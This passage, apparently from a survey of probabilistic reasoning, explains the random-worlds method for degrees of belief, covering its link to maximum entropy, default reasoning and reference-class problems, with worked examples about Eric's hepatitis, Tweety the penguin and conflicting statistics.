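With five patients and a tolerance of 0.2, the knowledge base allows three, four or five of them to have hepatitis:

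| Patients with hepatitis | Worlds | Worlds in which Eric has hepatitis |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 30 |
| 4 | 25 | 20 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 80 | 55 |

The degree of belief is 55/80, or about 0.69. It is below 0.8 because there are more ways to choose three of the five patients than to choose four. As the number of patients grows, worlds at the lower end of the permitted range increasingly outnumber the others, and the degree of belief approaches 0.6. With a tolerance of 0.01, it approaches 0.79. As the tolerance shrinks to 0, this limit approaches 0.8.

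If we took the limits in the opposite order, approximate equality would become exact equality. For any fixed *N*, a small enough tolerance permits only a proportion of exactly 80%, so no world with six jaundiced patients would fit the knowledge base. The problem would be worse for default rules. "Birds typically fly" would mean that all birds fly, and "penguins typically do not fly" would mean that no penguin flies, so there could be no penguins. When *N* goes to infinity first, a world with 10,000 birds that all fly except for 50 penguins satisfies both rules at a tolerance of 0.01.

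For a fixed tolerance, the proportion may keep fluctuating as *N* grows, for instance because the number of patients is sometimes a multiple of five and sometimes not. The full definition therefore uses the highest and lowest values that the proportion keeps returning to. If both approach the same number as the tolerances shrink, that number is the degree of belief; otherwise there is none. An agent who knows that the domain is small, say seven individuals, should not take the limit over *N* and can instead count the worlds of that size.

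### When there is no answer

In other cases the result depends on how the tolerances shrink. Grove, Halpern and Koller give an example in *Random Worlds and Maximum Entropy* in which the agent knows that either at most 30% or at least 70% of individuals have some property *P*, and the question is whether a certain individual has it. With tolerances, these become at most 0.3 + τ₁ and at least 0.7 − τ₂. In large domains, the worlds whose proportion of *P* is closest to one half outnumber the rest. If τ₁ is larger, the degree of belief approaches 0.3, and if τ₂ is larger, it approaches 0.7. If they are equal, it is 0.5. The agent does not know how the tolerances compare, so the method gives no degree of belief. Conflicting default rules, like the ones about Dick, who is both a Quaker and a Republican, have the same effect.

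The missing answer here is easy to accept, but changing "at least 70%" to "at least 60%" causes a problem. The limit then exists and is 0.6, which Grove and colleagues consider the answer we would want. I doubt that it is, because the method reaches 0.6 by treating the second alternative as certain. In a domain of 1,000, there are about 10²⁷ times as many worlds with a proportion of 60% as with 30%, so weighting worlds equally produces overwhelming confidence in the second alternative. Someone who knew only that one of the two alternatives held would normally want to keep both open.

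The method gives no answer in a related case, and Grove and colleagues defend this result. Suppose the agent knows that the proportion is approximately 0.3 or approximately 0.4, and also that it is not approximately 0.4. If both mentions of 0.4 mean the same thing, the answer is obviously 0.3. But if the first had been 0.399, the second statement would rule out nothing, and the answer would be 0.399. Measured figures are rarely accurate enough to distinguish 0.399 from 0.4, so Grove and colleagues think it unreasonable to act on an answer that depends on the difference. An agent who knows that the two figures are the same can express this by giving them the same tolerance, and then the answer is 0.3.

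### Why almost all worlds look alike

When the knowledge base uses only names and one-place predicates (properties of single individuals, such as having jaundice), we can often use maximum entropy to compute a degree of belief without counting worlds. The method would be of little practical use if we always had to count them.

Suppose the language has one property, *P*. The number of worlds in which *r* of the *N* individuals have *P* is the number of ways to choose those *r*, which is *N*!/(*r*!(*N* − *r*)!). With four individuals, there are 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 ways for *r* = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. (Each name multiplies all these counts by *N*, so we can ignore names for now.) Stirling's approximation replaces *m*! with (*m*/*e*)^*m*. If we write *p* for the proportion *r*/*N*, the count becomes roughly

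1 / (*p*^(*pN*) × (1 − *p*)^((1 − *p*)*N*)) = e^(*N*·H(*p*)), where H(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*).

H(*p*) is the entropy of the proportions. The approximation leaves out a factor that grows only like a power of *N*, and the exponential soon outgrows it. Entropy is highest at one half, so a domain of 100 has about 3,400 times as many worlds with a proportion of 50% as with 30%, and a domain of 1,000 has more than 10³⁵ times as many.

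With *k* properties, there are 2^*k* kinds of individual, one for each combination of properties an individual can have or lack. A list of proportions **p** = (*p*₁, *p*₂, ...) describes how common each kind is, and the number of worlds with those proportions again grows like e^(*N*·H(**p**)), where H(**p**) is the entropy of the list. The knowledge base rules out some lists, and nearly all the remaining worlds have proportions close to the permitted list with the highest entropy. Physicists have long used the same fact about the possible states of a gas, but they seldom ask about one particular molecule, as the doctor asks about Eric.

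This gives a way to compute degrees of belief. Suppose the agent knows only that at most 30% of individuals have *P*:

1. Find the permitted proportion with the highest entropy. With a tolerance of τ, it is 0.3 + τ, the one closest to one half.
2. Conclude that the actual proportion is very close to this figure. In a domain of 100, there are about 55,000 times as many worlds with 30% as with 20%, and the degree of belief that the proportion is close to 0.3 + τ approaches 1 as the domain grows.
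3. Add this conclusion to the knowledge base. This changes no other degree of belief, because the worlds it eliminates have a combined weight that shrinks to 0.
4. Use direct inference. The degree of belief that a given individual has *P* is 0.3 + τ, which approaches 0.3 as τ shrinks.

The convergence is fast. For a domain of exactly 100 individuals and a limit of exactly 30%, direct counting gives about 0.293.

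Kyburg's procedure would leave this agent with the interval [0, 0.3]. The random-worlds method gives a more precise answer from the same information, and the extra precision comes entirely from the equal weights. Whether this is an advantage depends on whether the agent would bet as if the proportion were at its upper limit.

### Black birds and other animals

Now suppose that 10% of animals are birds and 20% of birds are black. How strongly should we believe that Clyde, an animal about whom we know nothing else, is black? Bacchus and colleagues point out that being a bird and being black could be independent, in which case 20% of all animals would be black and the answer would be 0.2. The maximum-entropy proportions are different:

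| Kind of animal | Proportion |
|---|---|
| Black bird | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 |
| Bird that is not black | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 |
| Black animal that is not a bird | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 |
| Animal that is neither | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 |

The degree of belief that Clyde is black is therefore 0.02 + 0.45 = 0.47. The knowledge base does not restrict the colour of animals that are not birds, and far more worlds have half of them black than have a proportion much different from half. In a domain of 1,000 animals, 900 of which are not birds, worlds in which half of those 900 are black outnumber worlds in which 20% are by a factor of more than 10⁷⁵.

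Bacchus and colleagues consider it an overstatement to say, as people often do, that maximum entropy makes properties independent unless there is evidence to the contrary. Independence does hold in some cases. If 25% of patients have blue eyes, and 80% of jaundiced patients have hepatitis, the degree of belief that the jaundiced Eric has both blue eyes and hepatitis is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. Here the knowledge base gives the proportion of blue eyes among all patients. Independence fails in the Clyde example because the knowledge base gives the proportion of black animals only among birds, and the method does not treat the colour of birds as evidence about the colour of other animals.

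In Eric's example, the doctor's knowledge base contains no information about how common jaundice is, yet about 62% of all patients have it in the maximum-entropy proportions that Grove and colleagues calculate. This is because a patient with jaundice may or may not have hepatitis, while a patient without jaundice cannot have hepatitis, so there are more ways to arrange a population in which jaundice is common. The degree of belief that Eric has hepatitis is still 0.8, because he is known to have jaundice. But if the doctor knew nothing about another patient, Tom, the degree of belief that Tom has jaundice would be 0.62. A doctor who knows that jaundice is rare would have to add that to the knowledge base.

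### Where the shortcut fails for default rules

Grove and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, we can compute the degree of belief directly from the maximum-entropy proportions with all tolerances set to 0. The question must be about the properties of one individual, and the knowledge base must separate its information about that individual from its general information. There must be a single point of maximum entropy. Statements that a proportion is *not* approximately some figure must not affect where that point lies. The class that the individual is known to belong to must have a proportion above 0 at that point.

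Most examples of default reasoning violate this last condition. As in ε-semantics, penguins must be a vanishingly small proportion of birds. With the tolerances set to 0, the proportions of penguins and of flying penguins are both 0, so the ratio between them is 0/0. This loses information. Suppose an agent knows that Tweety is a penguin, that penguins are a vanishing proportion of animals, and that almost no penguins fly. The degree of belief that Tweety flies is 0. Without the statement that almost no penguins fly, it is 0.5. Yet the maximum-entropy proportions at tolerance 0 are the same in both cases.

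We can recover the lost information by tracking how fast each proportion shrinks as the tolerance shrinks, which is what the rule costs of Goldszmidt, Morris and Pearl measure. Their system treats each possible combination of Tweety's properties as a separate world. The random-worlds method treats it as a kind of individual, and its probability becomes the proportion of individuals of that kind. Grove and colleagues prove that, if all the rules share one tolerance, a conclusion follows in the system of Goldszmidt and colleagues if and only if it has a degree of belief of 1 under random worlds.

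This justifies the maximum-entropy treatment of defaults in a different way, by deriving it from counting worlds. An agent can give each rule its own tolerance to avoid treating exceptions to all rules as about equally rare.

### What a computer can and cannot work out

For knowledge bases with only one-place predicates, a program can often compute degrees of belief using existing algorithms for maximizing entropy. This can take a lot of computation. With 20 symptoms and diseases, there are 2²⁰, or more than a million, kinds of patient, and maximizing entropy is hard in general, although some heuristics work well in practice. If the knowledge base also contains no statistics or defaults, only facts in first-order logic that are consistent with arbitrarily large domains, the degree of belief always exists and a program can always compute it.

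The situation changes once the knowledge base contains a relation between two individuals, such as "*x* infected *y*". We can picture a world with one such relation as a network of points joined by arrows. Each point may have any number of neighbours, so there are infinitely many properties for it to have or lack. In almost all large networks, every point differs from every other in some property that the language can express. There is no finite list of kinds whose proportions would summarize a world, so there is nothing obvious to take the entropy of. Grove and colleagues conjecture that maximum entropy has no useful counterpart here, but they have not proved it.

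They proved in an earlier paper that no general algorithm can compute degrees of belief for such knowledge bases, even without statistics, and that no algorithm can decide in general whether the limit exists. The proofs use knowledge bases whose worlds imitate the steps of a computer program, so a method for finding the degrees of belief could also be used to answer questions about programs that no algorithm can answer. Bacchus and colleagues reply that typical knowledge bases do not encode computer programs, and that many applications, including medical diagnosis from symptoms, need only one-place predicates. The reply is fair, but relations were a large part of the case for using first-order logic.

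The definition of the method does not change when there are relations, and some results about it, such as the one that supports direct inference, hold for the whole language. In the elephant example, liking is a relation, but we can settle whether a particular elephant likes Fred without counting worlds or maximizing anything. We lack a procedure that works for every question. When the knowledge base has only one-place predicates but the question involves relations, Grove and colleagues extend their procedure to many such questions.

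### Earlier and later versions

W. E. Johnson in 1932 and Rudolf Carnap in the 1950s had already based probabilities on a uniform treatment of possible worlds or of the kinds of individual in them. They worked mostly with one-place predicates and knowledge bases that contained no statistics. Carnap wanted to explain how we learn general laws from instances, and he gave up weighting worlds equally because it does not allow such learning.

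In 1989, Lokendra Shastri defined degrees of belief by counting, much as the random-worlds method does. His language could express how many individuals belonged to a class, but he fixed the size of the domain and did not use approximate equality, so he did not need to take limits. In the same year, Jeff Paris and Alena Vencovská showed that a maximum-entropy calculation gives the degrees of belief for a language of approximate proportions. That language had no names and could not express, for instance, that two properties are independent. Grove and colleagues extended the result to a much larger language.

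Before the four collaborated, Bacchus's *Default Reasoning from Statistics* (1991) developed a logic in which an agent who knows that most birds fly may have a degree of belief above 0.5 that Tweety does. *Random worlds and maximum entropy* (Grove, Halpern and Koller 1992) gave the first version of the entropy result. *Statistical Foundations for Default Reasoning* (Bacchus, Grove and colleagues 1993) then presented the random-worlds method as a system for default reasoning.

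The random-worlds method was later extended to actions. A program that reasons about change has to assume that most things stay as they are, for example that painting a block does not move it, without a separate rule for everything that each action leaves unchanged. This is the *frame problem*. *Forming Beliefs About a Changing World* (Bacchus, Grove and colleagues, 1994) derives a simple solution from the random-worlds approach. It also derives, as a default, that the outcome of an action depends on the current state and not on how that state came about. These results require a suitable way of writing down causes and times. With the most straightforward one, the method gives unintuitive answers about what causes what, as Bacchus and colleagues acknowledge in their 1996 paper.

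## Which requirements the random-worlds method satisfies

The definition of the random-worlds method has no rule for choosing a reference class or ranking defaults. Grove and colleagues still call the method "remarkably successful" at meeting the requirements of both reference-class reasoning (citing Kyburg's *The Reference Class*) and default reasoning (citing Ginsberg's 1987 collection of papers). The evidence is a series of theorems in the 1996 paper by Bacchus and colleagues. Each theorem shows that, for knowledge bases of a certain form, counting worlds gives the answer required by one of the two traditions. The value of the claim therefore depends on how many knowledge bases have one of these forms.

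Below, *K* is the knowledge base, and Pr(*S* | *K*) is the degree of belief in a statement *S* that the method computes from *K* after taking both limits.

### The basic default properties

*S* is a default conclusion from *K* if Pr(*S* | *K*) = 1. With this definition, Bacchus and colleagues prove that the method satisfies Reflexivity, Left Logical Equivalence, Right Weakening, Cut, Cautious Monotonicity, And, and Or, which together make up the system **P**. Cut and Cautious Monotonicity follow from an identity that holds for any domain size and any tolerances:

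Pr(*S* | *K* and *T*) × Pr(*T* | *K*) + Pr(*S* | *K* and not-*T*) × Pr(not-*T* | *K*) = Pr(*S* | *K*).

If *T* is a default conclusion from *K*, Pr(*T* | *K*) approaches 1 and the worlds where *T* is false contribute almost nothing to the degree of belief in *S*, so adding *T* to *K* leaves that degree of belief unchanged. This is stronger than Cut and Cautious Monotonicity, which apply only when the degree of belief in *S* is 1, because it also holds for other values, such as 0.3. The Or rule holds because the share of exceptions among worlds that fit *K*₁ or *K*₂ is at most the sum of the two separate shares, and both shrink to 0.

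Poole's example of a broken arm shows why the Or rule matters. People can typically use their left arm, but not if it is broken, and the same goes for the right arm. We know that Eric has broken at least one arm, but not which. Default logic cannot establish which arm is broken, so neither rule about broken arms applies, and the only extension is one in which Eric can use both arms.

Under the random-worlds method, if we knew that Eric's left arm was broken, we would conclude that he could not use it, and so that at least one of his arms was unusable. We would conclude the same if we knew that his right arm was broken. By the Or rule, we can therefore draw this conclusion when we know only that he has broken one or the other.

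Rational Monotonicity holds with a proviso. If *S* is a default conclusion from *K*, and not-*T* is not, then *S* is a default conclusion from *K* and *T* together, provided that Pr(*S* | *K* and *T*) exists. It always exists if Pr(*T* | *K*) does. The proof uses the inequality

Pr(not-*S* | *K* and *T*) ≤ Pr(not-*S* | *K*) / Pr(*T* | *K*).

The numerator shrinks to 0. If the denominator approaches some number above 0, the fraction also shrinks to 0. But if Pr(*T* | *K*) has no limit, the denominator may shrink as fast as the numerator for some ways of reducing the tolerances.

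For example, suppose very few patients have disease A, very few have disease B, and very few of those with A develop a complication that nobody else gets. Eric has A or B. We conclude that he does not have the complication, since it would be unlikely even if he had A. A test then shows that he has B or the complication. Under Rational Monotonicity, we would keep our conclusion and infer that he has B. But we don't know whether B is rarer than the complication. Random worlds gives no degree of belief here, because the answer depends on how the three tolerances compare. This seems right, and it supports Ginsberg's doubts about Rational Monotonicity.

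### Statistics that fit the individual exactly

The theorem on direct inference concerns an individual *c* about whom the agent knows only that *c* belongs to a class *R*. Suppose that *K* consists of this statement and some other statements *K*′. Suppose also that, for all sufficiently small tolerances, *K* implies that the proportion of *R* with the property *P* lies between α and β. If the name *c* does not appear in *K*′ or in the definitions of *R* and *P*, then

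α ≤ Pr(*c* has *P* | *K*) ≤ β,

provided that the degree of belief exists. It always does when α and β are the same number.

To prove this, we group together the worlds that differ only in which individual is *c*. Within a group, *R* always has the same members, and *c* can be any of them, because *K* contains no information about *c* except that it belongs to *R*. Each group therefore has one world for each member of *R*, and the share of its worlds in which *c* has *P* is the proportion of *R* that has *P*. That share lies between α and β in every group, so it also does across all the worlds. The earlier count with five jaundiced patients was a small case of this argument.

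Suppose a doctor knows that 80% of jaundiced patients have hepatitis, that at most 5% of all patients have it, that jaundiced patients with a fever typically have it, and that a patient named Tom has it. If the doctor knows nothing about Eric except that he has jaundice, the random-worlds method gives a degree of belief of 0.8 that he has hepatitis. The information about all patients, about jaundiced patients with a fever, and about Tom doesn't change this value.

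Direct inference for defaults is the special case in which α and β are both 1. The conclusion that Tweety the penguin does not fly follows without the separate rule of specificity that Kyburg's and Ginsberg's systems need.

The condition about names prevents absurd results. Suppose about half of all patients have the property "is over sixty or is Eric". Without the condition, direct inference would give a degree of belief of 0.5 that Eric has this property, but he certainly has it, so the degree of belief must be 1.

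Random worlds uses the same reference class as Kyburg here, but it gives a single number instead of an interval. If the doctor knows only that between 75% and 85% of jaundiced patients have hepatitis, Kyburg keeps the whole interval. The theorem guarantees a degree of belief within it, and the method gives 0.75, the value closest to one half. Someone who thinks, as Kyburg did, that imprecise statistics should lead to imprecise probabilities will not regard this requirement as met.

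The theorem does cover Kyburg's example of ten cages, in which specificity was not enough. Bacchus and colleagues allow an "individual" to be a complex object, such as a sequence of coin tosses, so a draw from the cages can be an individual. Given the frequencies for the small cages and the big one, about 60% of all draws yield a penguin, so direct inference gives a degree of belief of 0.6 that a particular draw does. But the agent has to describe Tweety as the result of a draw. If the knowledge base contains only the figures for the birds in the room and the fact that Tweety is one of them, the degree of belief that Tweety flies is 0.9.

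Reference classes can also consist of pairs. In the example where elephants typically like zookeepers but typically do not like the zookeeper Fred, suppose that Clyde is an elephant and Eric is another zookeeper. To find the degree of belief that Clyde likes Eric, we use the class of all pairs of an elephant and a zookeeper. The elephant likes the zookeeper in almost all of these pairs, and we know nothing more about Clyde and Eric, so the degree of belief is 1. We cannot use this class for Clyde and Fred, because Fred's name appears in the other rule. Instead, we use the class of elephants and the property of liking Fred, which gives a degree of belief of 0.

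Lehmann and Magidor offer another solution using Rational Monotonicity, but it fails if Eric is exceptional in some way, even one unrelated to zookeeping. In *Conditional First-Order Logic Revisited*, Friedman, Halpern and Koller (1996) find that logics based on orderings of normality cannot handle exceptional individuals at all when extended in a straightforward way to statements about individuals. They propose replacing the orderings with a more general measure of plausibility.

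We can also apply direct inference repeatedly. For example, if we know that people who normally go to bed late normally rise late, and that Alice normally goes to bed late, the first application gives a degree of belief of 1 that Alice normally rises late. We can add this conclusion to the knowledge base without changing any other degree of belief. The second application uses the class of days and gives a degree of belief of 1 that Alice will rise late tomorrow.

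### Individuals about whom the agent knows more

A hospital record contains much more about Eric than his jaundice. If he is also tall, the theorem on direct inference no longer applies, because the doctor has no figures for tall patients with jaundice. The theorem on specificity and inheritance lets the doctor ignore such extra facts if there is one class *R* that is minimal among the classes with relevant statistics. It requires that

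1. *K* implies that *c* belongs to *R*;
2. every class for which *K* contains a statistic about *P* either contains the whole of *R* or has no member in common with it;
3. the terms that define *P* appear in *K* only in these statistics, as the property whose proportion the statistic gives;
4. the name *c* does not appear in the definition of *P*.

If *K* implies that the proportion of *R*s that have *P* lies between α and β for all sufficiently small tolerances, then Pr(*c* has *P* | *K*) also lies between α and β, provided that this probability exists.

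Bacchus and colleagues give the example of Opus, a black penguin with a large nose. The agent knows that 90% of penguins, 1% of sparrows, 5% of birds, 30% of animals and almost all fish swim. Penguins are the minimal class, since birds and animals include all penguins, and sparrows and fish include none. The degree of belief that Opus swims is therefore 0.9.

The proof keeps Opus fixed and changes which penguins swim. Take a world with 100 penguins, of which 90 swim. We can choose any 90 as the swimmers without affecting the figures for birds and animals, because those figures depend on how many penguins swim, not on which ones. The figures for sparrows and fish do not involve penguins. Every choice therefore gives a world that fits the knowledge base, and Opus swims in 90% of these worlds. His colour and nose stay the same, so they do not affect the count.

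The random-worlds method gives the expected result in all three test cases for inheritance. It concludes that Tweety the yellow penguin does not fly, because penguins are the minimal reference class for flying. It concludes that Tweety is warm-blooded, because the knowledge base's only statistic about warm blood concerns birds, and that Tweety is easy to see, because the only statistic about being easy to see concerns yellow things. System Z gives only the first of these results. In the random-worlds method, being an unusual bird with respect to flying does not affect the conclusion about warm blood, because we can change which birds are cold-blooded without changing which birds fly.

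Lehmann and Magidor disagree with the second result. They would form no expectation about whether Jon, the short Swede, is blond, while the theorem gives a degree of belief of 1 that he is. Their practical objection is that no true rule could correct a mistaken conclusion. This objection fails here, because adding "half of short Swedes are blond" makes short Swedes the minimal class and lowers the degree of belief to 0.5. Someone may still think that an agent should not guess about Jon's hair in the first place.

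As in the maximum-entropy system, the guess also depends on how we state the rule. With a tolerance of 0.01, the single rule "Swedes are typically tall and blond" allows 1% of Swedes to lack at least one of the two properties, while the separate rules "Swedes are typically tall" and "Swedes are typically blond" allow up to 2%. The two versions are not logically equivalent, so Left Logical Equivalence does not require the same answer for both. Under the single rule, condition 3 fails because "blond" appears as part of "tall and blond". The exceptions divide evenly among short blond, short dark and tall dark Swedes, so half of the short Swedes are blond and the degree of belief that Jon is blond is 0.5.

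If Eric has a fever and the doctor knows of no connection between fever and hepatitis, the degree of belief that he has hepatitis remains 0.8. If the doctor also knows that jaundiced patients with a fever typically have hepatitis, these patients become the minimal reference class, and the degree of belief rises to 1.

### Properties that have nothing to do with each other

Suppose now that the doctor has the statistic about jaundiced patients with a fever, knows that Eric is tall, and does not know whether he has a fever. Condition 2 fails for the class of jaundiced patients, since those with a fever are only a part of it. The degree of belief is still 0.8, but the proof needs a theorem on independence. If the vocabularies of *K*₁ and *K*₂ have nothing in common except the name *c*, and *S*₁ uses only the first vocabulary and *S*₂ only the second, then

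Pr(*S*₁ and *S*₂ | *K*₁ and *K*₂) = Pr(*S*₁ | *K*₁) × Pr(*S*₂ | *K*₂).

Once we fix which individual is *c*, we can combine any arrangement of the first set of properties with any arrangement of the second, so the numbers of worlds multiply, and so do the proportions. For example, if Eric is a patient and 40% of patients are over 60, the degree of belief that he is over 60 and has hepatitis is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. If Eric is tall, we let *K*₂ contain only the statement that he is tall, and the other factor is still 0.8.

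This also completes the broken-arm example. The rules about left arms and those about right arms have only Eric in common, so if his left arm is broken, we still expect him to be able to use his right arm, and vice versa. The Or rule then gives the conclusion that he can use at least one arm. With the earlier result, it follows that he can use exactly one. The method does not determine which arm unless we give the rules for both arms the same tolerances, in which case the degree of belief is 0.5 for each.

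The theorem also covers some exceptional zookeepers. If very few people are over two metres tall and Eric is one of them, we still conclude that Clyde likes him, since the rules about liking do not involve height.

Koller and Halpern (1996), in *Irrelevance and Conditioning in First-Order Probabilistic Logic*, trace the ability to ignore irrelevant information to a form of independence, and give a procedure for determining when that independence still holds after new knowledge is added. Bacchus and colleagues see this work as a step towards identifying which priors, other than equal weights, would support theorems like their own.

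### Gerrymandered classes and useful ones

Kyburg had to ban some classes to prevent a doctor from reasoning about Eric from the class made up of Eric and all jaundiced patients without hepatitis, but the random-worlds method needs no ban. Suppose there are 1,000 jaundiced patients, including Eric, and 800 of them have hepatitis. If Eric does not have it, the artificial class has 200 members, none with hepatitis. If he does, it has 201 members, one with hepatitis, or about 0.5%. Less than 1% of the class has hepatitis in either case, so adding that fact to the knowledge base eliminates no worlds, and the degree of belief that Eric has hepatitis stays at 0.8.

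The general proof relies on the rule that adding a default conclusion to the knowledge base does not change any degrees of belief. In large domains, the proportion of the artificial class that has hepatitis is close to 0 in almost all worlds that fit the original knowledge base. This statistic therefore already has a degree of belief of 1, so adding it does not change the degree of belief that Eric has hepatitis. Someone who knew that *exactly* 0% of the class had hepatitis could deduce that Eric did not have it. However, nobody could find out that exact figure without first examining Eric.

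The statistic for Tay-Sachs disease is informative. If the agent knows only that a baby belongs to one of the two affected populations, the degree of belief that the baby has the disease is 0.5. Adding the statement that 2% of babies in the two populations together have it eliminates nearly all the worlds. The combined class satisfies the conditions for a minimal class, so the degree of belief is 0.02, even if the agent knows which population the baby belongs to.

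This answers the earlier question of how to separate the two classes without relying on the word "or". The test is whether the statistic eliminates worlds, which depends on everything else the agent knows. If the agent also learned that the two populations were equally large and did not overlap, and that 3% of the French Canadian babies had the disease, the figure for the other population would have to be 1% to give an average of 2%. The degree of belief for a baby of east-European Jewish extraction would then be 0.01, not the 0.02 given by the combined class.

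### The maximum-entropy system and Geffner's anomaly

When all the rules share one tolerance, random worlds gives the same default conclusions as the maximum-entropy system of Goldszmidt, Morris and Pearl, as Bacchus and colleagues showed in 1993. The theorems about random worlds therefore also apply to that system. For example, Goldszmidt, Morris and Pearl had shown through examples that their system allows inheritance, and the theorem on minimal classes gives exact conditions under which it does.

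The shared tolerance causes a problem, which Bacchus and colleagues illustrate with an example from Geffner, adapted here to concrete classes. Evening students typically have jobs, and people who live with their parents typically do not. Mark is an evening student who lives with his parents, so the rules conflict, and the maximum-entropy system draws no conclusion about whether he has a job. Suppose we add the rule that students in general typically do not have jobs. If this has any bearing on Mark, it should count against his having a job. According to Bacchus and colleagues, however, the system now concludes that he has one. They explain that evening students must now be a tiny fraction of all students, while the class of people who live with their parents is as large as before, so the rule about evening students, the smaller class, takes precedence.

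The rule costs from the earlier section give a milder result. Before the addition, both rules cost 1, so the total cost is 1 whether or not Mark has a job. After it, the rule about evening students costs 2, because any evening student who obeys it breaks the new rule about students. If Mark has no job, he breaks the rule about evening students, at a cost of 2. If he has one, he breaks the rule about students and the rule about people who live with their parents, which cost 1 each. The totals are still equal, so no conclusion follows. In the maximum-entropy solution, the degree of belief that Mark has a job rises from 0.6 to 0.75, but not to 1. Under System Z, which considers only the highest level of rule that Mark breaks, it does follow that he has a job.

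The change is still in the wrong direction. Bacchus and colleagues recommend giving each rule its own tolerance, but then the method gives no degree of belief before or after the new rule is added, because the result depends on how the tolerances compare. For any fixed, small tolerances, the new rule still roughly doubles the odds that Mark has a job. Separate tolerances keep the agent from acting on the anomaly but don't remove its cause, which is that the new rule changes the relative sizes of the classes.

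### Just outside the conditions

The conditions for a minimal class are strict. The knowledge base that opens the 1996 paper already violates them, because it includes the rule that patients with hepatitis typically have a fever. "Hepatitis" appears there as the class and not as the property whose proportion the statistic gives, so condition 3 fails. If all we know about Eric is that he has jaundice, the theorem on direct inference still gives 0.8. But suppose that he also has a fever. Of every 100 jaundiced patients, 80 have hepatitis, and nearly all of these have a fever. The doctor has no information about fever among the other 20, so in almost all worlds about half of them have one. The degree of belief that Eric has hepatitis is therefore

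80 / (80 + 10) ≈ 0.89.

Here condition 3 excludes a case in which the extra fact matters. A fever is a sign of hepatitis, so the degree of belief should rise. But the exact amount depends on the 50% rate of fever among the other patients, which comes only from weighting worlds equally.

In other cases, a violation of condition 3 makes no difference. Adding that all patients with hepatitis have jaundice leaves the degree of belief that Eric has hepatitis at 0.8, even if the doctor also knows that he is a child. Bacchus and colleagues made the condition so strict because a rich language has many indirect ways of restricting a property. If everyone with a certain antibody has hepatitis, and Eric has the antibody, then he has hepatitis, whatever the statistics for jaundice. A theorem whose conditions covered only explicit statistics would not account for this.

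The theorem on minimal classes also does not extend to pairs of individuals. Suppose that in 20% of all pairs of patients, the first has hepatitis and the second does not. If we know nothing else, the degree of belief that Tom has hepatitis and Eric does not is 0.2. If we then learn that "Tom" and "Eric" are two names for the same person, it must drop to 0. A version of the theorem for pairs would still give 0.2.

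When their conditions are met, the theorems on the default properties, direct inference, minimal classes and independence hold for the whole language, including relations and nested defaults. The link with the maximum-entropy system holds only for one-place predicates and a shared tolerance. Bacchus and colleagues had no general theorem about inheritance in a hierarchy of defaults and strict facts, although they were working on one. They did not want such a theorem for ordinary statistics, such as 90%, because the method also uses statistics for subclasses that the individual may or may not belong to.

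For many of the more complicated examples in the literature on defaults, they could find the method's answer only with a special argument. They remark that these arguments seemed to become more complex as the examples became more controversial. They also point out that researchers had no general framework for evaluating default systems and mostly checked whether a system gave the expected answers to standard examples. So the method is best supported where people already agreed about the answer, and less well supported where the traditions, or the authors within one of them, disagree.

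## When reference classes conflict: choose, withhold or combine

In most of the examples so far, one reference class was obviously the best. Bacchus and colleagues observe that this is not always the case, and they discuss three kinds of conflict. Our figures for the narrower class may be vague. The figures we have may be about a class narrower than the one we know the individual belongs to. Or we may have figures for two classes that overlap, with neither containing the other. A theory of direct inference can respond by choosing one class, withholding a conclusion, or combining the figures.

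### Vague figures for the narrower class

Suppose again that between 70% and 80% of birds chirp, that at most 99% of magpies do, and that Tweety is a magpie. Kyburg's strength rule gives [0.7, 0.8]. Bacchus and colleagues prove that the random-worlds method gives an answer in the same interval without a special rule. Their theorem covers any chain of nested classes when we know that the individual belongs to the smallest. If one class's interval lies strictly inside all the others, the degree of belief, if it exists, lies in that interval. The smallest class must not be a vanishing proportion of the domain, and the knowledge base must not mention the property outside these statistics.

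The theorem holds because, in a large domain, almost every way of choosing which birds are magpies gives magpies nearly the same proportion of chirpers as birds in general. Very few choices make more than 99% of magpies chirp, so the 99% limit rules out almost no worlds. The degree of belief that Tweety chirps is 0.7, the value in the interval for birds closest to one half.

The methods give different answers when the intervals overlap but neither contains the other. Kyburg then switches to the narrower class. In the theories that Pollock and Bacchus each published in 1990, as Thorn describes them, the narrower class overrides the wider one only if the two conclusions are inconsistent. Otherwise both conclusions stand, and the agent can use the values they have in common.

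| What we know about magpies | Kyburg | Pollock and Bacchus (1990) | Random worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 99% chirp | [0.7, 0.8] | [0.7, 0.8] | 0.7 |
| At most 79% chirp | [0, 0.79] | [0.7, 0.79] | 0.7 |
| At most 60% chirp | [0, 0.6] | [0, 0.6] | 0.6 |

The theorem covers only the top row, but maximizing entropy gives the other random-worlds figures. These figures change gradually as the limit on magpies falls, while Kyburg's interval suddenly widens when the limit drops below 80%. Wallmann's *A Bayesian Solution to the Conflict of Narrowness and Precision* (2017) shows how large such jumps can be, using an example in which an individual belongs to five nested classes. Under Kyburg and Teng's 2001 rules, lowering one end of one interval from 0.2 to 0.19 moves the answer from [0.21, 0.22] to [0.4, 0.8]. Maximizing entropy gives 0.4 in both cases.

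The lenient rule has a different fault. In *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, Thorn considers an individual who belongs to two classes, one inside the other. At most 60% of one class has some property, and at least 60% of the other does. An agent who accepts both resulting bounds on the probability that the individual has the property must set it at exactly 0.6. Thorn finds it implausible that two very vague statistics should yield an exact probability. The random-worlds method also gives 0.6 here.

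Another case, which Wallmann takes from a 1987 paper by Stone, is a problem for both Kyburg and random worlds. The Ace Urn Company fills urns with balls, 51% of them red. The proportion of red balls in urns from its Taiwan division is between 1% and 52%. We draw a ball from an urn made in Taiwan and win a meal if we guess its colour. Since 0.51 lies inside the range for Taiwan, Kyburg's probability for red is 0.51, so on his view we should guess red. Maximizing entropy also gives 0.51. Stone and Wallmann think we should guess black.

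They seem to be right unless the divisions are very similar. Suppose the divisions' proportions form a bell curve around the company's 51%. Taiwan's proportion is at most 52%, which rules out most of the upper half of the curve and almost none of the lower half. If the standard deviation is more than about two percentage points, the average of what remains is below one half, and black is the better guess. Random worlds does not capture this because it treats the Taiwan balls like any other set of balls from the company. In a large domain nearly all such sets are very close to 51% red, so the 52% limit makes no difference.

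### Accuracy as a reason to prefer the narrower class

Reichenbach held that a narrower class should take precedence because dividing a class can only improve the score of someone who bets on its members. Thorn gives a more general argument, about the accuracy of degrees of belief, in *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes*.

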